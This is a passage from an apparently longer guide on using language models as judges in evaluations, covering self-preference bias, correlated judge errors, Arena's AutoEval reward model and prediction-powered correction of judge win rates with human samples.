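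Formatting can also change a verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that GPT-4o often reversed its choice after researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. GPT-4o is an old model, but many published results depend on its verdicts, including the ArenaHard experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality deserves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to change how well the models recognized their own text, and found that better recognition went with stronger self-preference.

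Newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions, and each ranked all eight answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those same responses.

Self-preference is easy to mismeasure, since a strong model may score its own answers highly just because they are good. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that, in a raw comparison, three of ten judges gave their own work significantly higher scores and two gave it significantly lower ones. The apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences.

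*PRIMEAPE* uses a more careful measure. It calculates how much more a judge favors a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. This removes the effects of answer quality and of any bias the judges share. Testers can avoid much of this favoritism by choosing a judge from a company whose models are not in the test.

### Using several judges

A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. In the coding sessions, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

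Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) reached a less encouraging result in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers with known labels. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges as accurate as Peng and colleagues' would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on coding. The actual judges' errors were mostly different, but they coincided three or four times as often as chance would predict. By the same measure, the judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* would overlap by roughly 40%. Part of the remaining difference may come from the task, since shared taste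 can affect a choice between whole answers more than a judgment on a narrow criterion.

The formula given earlier for several raters on one prompt also applies to judges. In one study, three judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.56 were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller judges had a lower average correlation, 0.21, but were still worth only 3.5. When the researchers drew samples of 100 pairs on one type of task, treating every vote as independent produced a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Testers who pool judges' votes without accounting for the correlation will report differences that the data do not support.

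Agreement among judges can also hide a badly designed scale. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine models agreed well about whether comments called for violence (alpha of 0.76), but did not use the five answer options as an ordered scale, on which each step up requires a more hateful comment.

### Arena's AutoEval

Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Its judge is a reward model trained on millions of past votes, so it predicts what Arena's voters would choose without following a written rubric. Arena describes four steps:

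1. Take a real prompt, and an answer that another model gave to it, from the live site.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompt.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and convert the difference into a probability of winning.
4. Combine these probabilities with people's votes on other models to calculate the new model's score.

Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

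To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The ranking correlated with the one from live votes at more than 0.98. This is a fair test because the reward model's training data included neither the new models nor the votes on them. However, a high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from weak to strong. In direct comparisons, AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time if the true gap exceeded 10 points and every time if it exceeded 15, but many leading models are closer together than that.

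The reward model predicted votes 8% to 10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini models used as judges. It was trained on these voters' choices, so its higher accuracy reflects a closer fit to their tastes and doesn't show that it judges quality better. Those tastes change as people get used to better models, so Arena has to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full evaluation. A developer who shortlists from many variants of one model is in effect doing best-of-n sampling against a reward model, and risks the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

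### Why agreement with raters is a limited standard

Testers usually check a judge by how often it agrees with human raters, which treats every disagreement as the judge's mistake. Suppose raters pick the better answer 80% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. A judge that copies the raters' every choice agrees with them 100% of the time but is right only 80% of the time, so a tester who goes by agreement will choose the worse judge.

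The fact-checker SAFE was usually right when it disagreed with crowdworkers, so a judge trained to match the crowdworkers would have learned their errors. Similarly, a judge trained on votes from raters who favor long or flattering answers will favor them too.

A judge can even match people's preferences without assessing the content in any depth. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, largely from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A simple regression on nine features predicted these preferences about as well as leading language models did. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, ahead of factuality. Language models had supplied some of the feature scores, so the regression partly depended on them, but its final step was only a weighted sum.

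A single agreement figure also doesn't show how judges differ. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges favored longer answers, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. Testers need to know which biases a judge has, because a preference for length matters more in some comparisons than in others.

When several judges reject the same human label, the label may be wrong, or the judges may be making the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and across two kinds of judge. Its data could not show whether the judges applied the criteria too literally, had similar training, or lacked unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. Someone has to examine the disputed cases to find out.

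### Correcting a judge with a human sample

If the aim is to learn what people would say, testers can use a small set of human judgments to correct a large set of model judgments. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The calculation is:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the large set − (judge's win rate − people's win rate on the shared sample)

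Suppose the judge gives a model a 60% win rate on 10,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, rated by both the judge and people, the model's win rate is 4 points higher by the judge's ratings than by people's. The corrected estimate is 60 − 4 = 56%.

Its uncertainty has two sources: the choice of the 10,000 prompts and the estimate of the 4-point gap. If N is the number of prompts in the large set and n the number in the shared sample, the standard error is:

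√(σ²(J)/N + σ²(D)/n)

Here σ²(J) is the variance of the judge's verdicts. D is the judge's verdict minus the human one on each prompt, so it is 1 if only the judge prefers the model, −1 if only the person does, and 0 if they agree. Its variance, σ²(D), grows as they disagree more often, even if most of the disagreements cancel out in the average.

The table shows the result for different rates of agreement, assuming no ties. For comparison, 500 human judgments alone would have a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points.

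| Agreement between judge and people | Margin of error for the 56% | Human judgments needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.9 points | 400 |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 590 |
| 90% | 2.9 points | 1,120 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 2,040 |

If the judge agrees with human raters 80% of the time, about the level Zheng and colleagues reported, its 10,000 verdicts reduce the margin of error only as much as about 90 extra human judgments would. Increasing the large set to a million prompts would cut the margin only from 4.0 to 3.9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 human-rated prompts. At 70% agreement, the basic method is less precise than using the human ratings alone. PPI++, a refinement, avoids this by giving a less informative judge less weight.

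The prompts sent to human raters must be a random sample of the large set, or the gap measured on them will not apply to that set. Suppose the judge's overall win rate is 60%, but it is 10 points too high on prompts that call for long answers and correct on all others. If 40% of prompts call for long answers, the true gap is 4 points and the corrected win rate is 56%. If testers send people mostly difficult cases, and 80% of those call for long answers, they will measure a gap of 8 points and wrongly correct the win rate to 52%.

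The sample must also include the models under test. In *EuroExec*, the judge's rubric score was 0.40 too high for Claude Fable 5 and 0.32 too low for Mistral Large, so a correction measured on one model would have made the other's score less accurate. The sample must be recent too, because the judge's error can change when the judge is updated, users' prompts change or people's expectations shift.

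The correction moves the score toward the raters' beliefs. If raters miss confidently stated factual errors that the judge catches, the correction will remove the judge's advantage. To measure truthfulness, testers can spend their budget on fewer, more careful judgments by specialists with time to check the evidence. The sample need not be enormous. Arnal and colleagues calculated that about 100 of their 413 questions would typically have been enough to separate each of the six models from the next.
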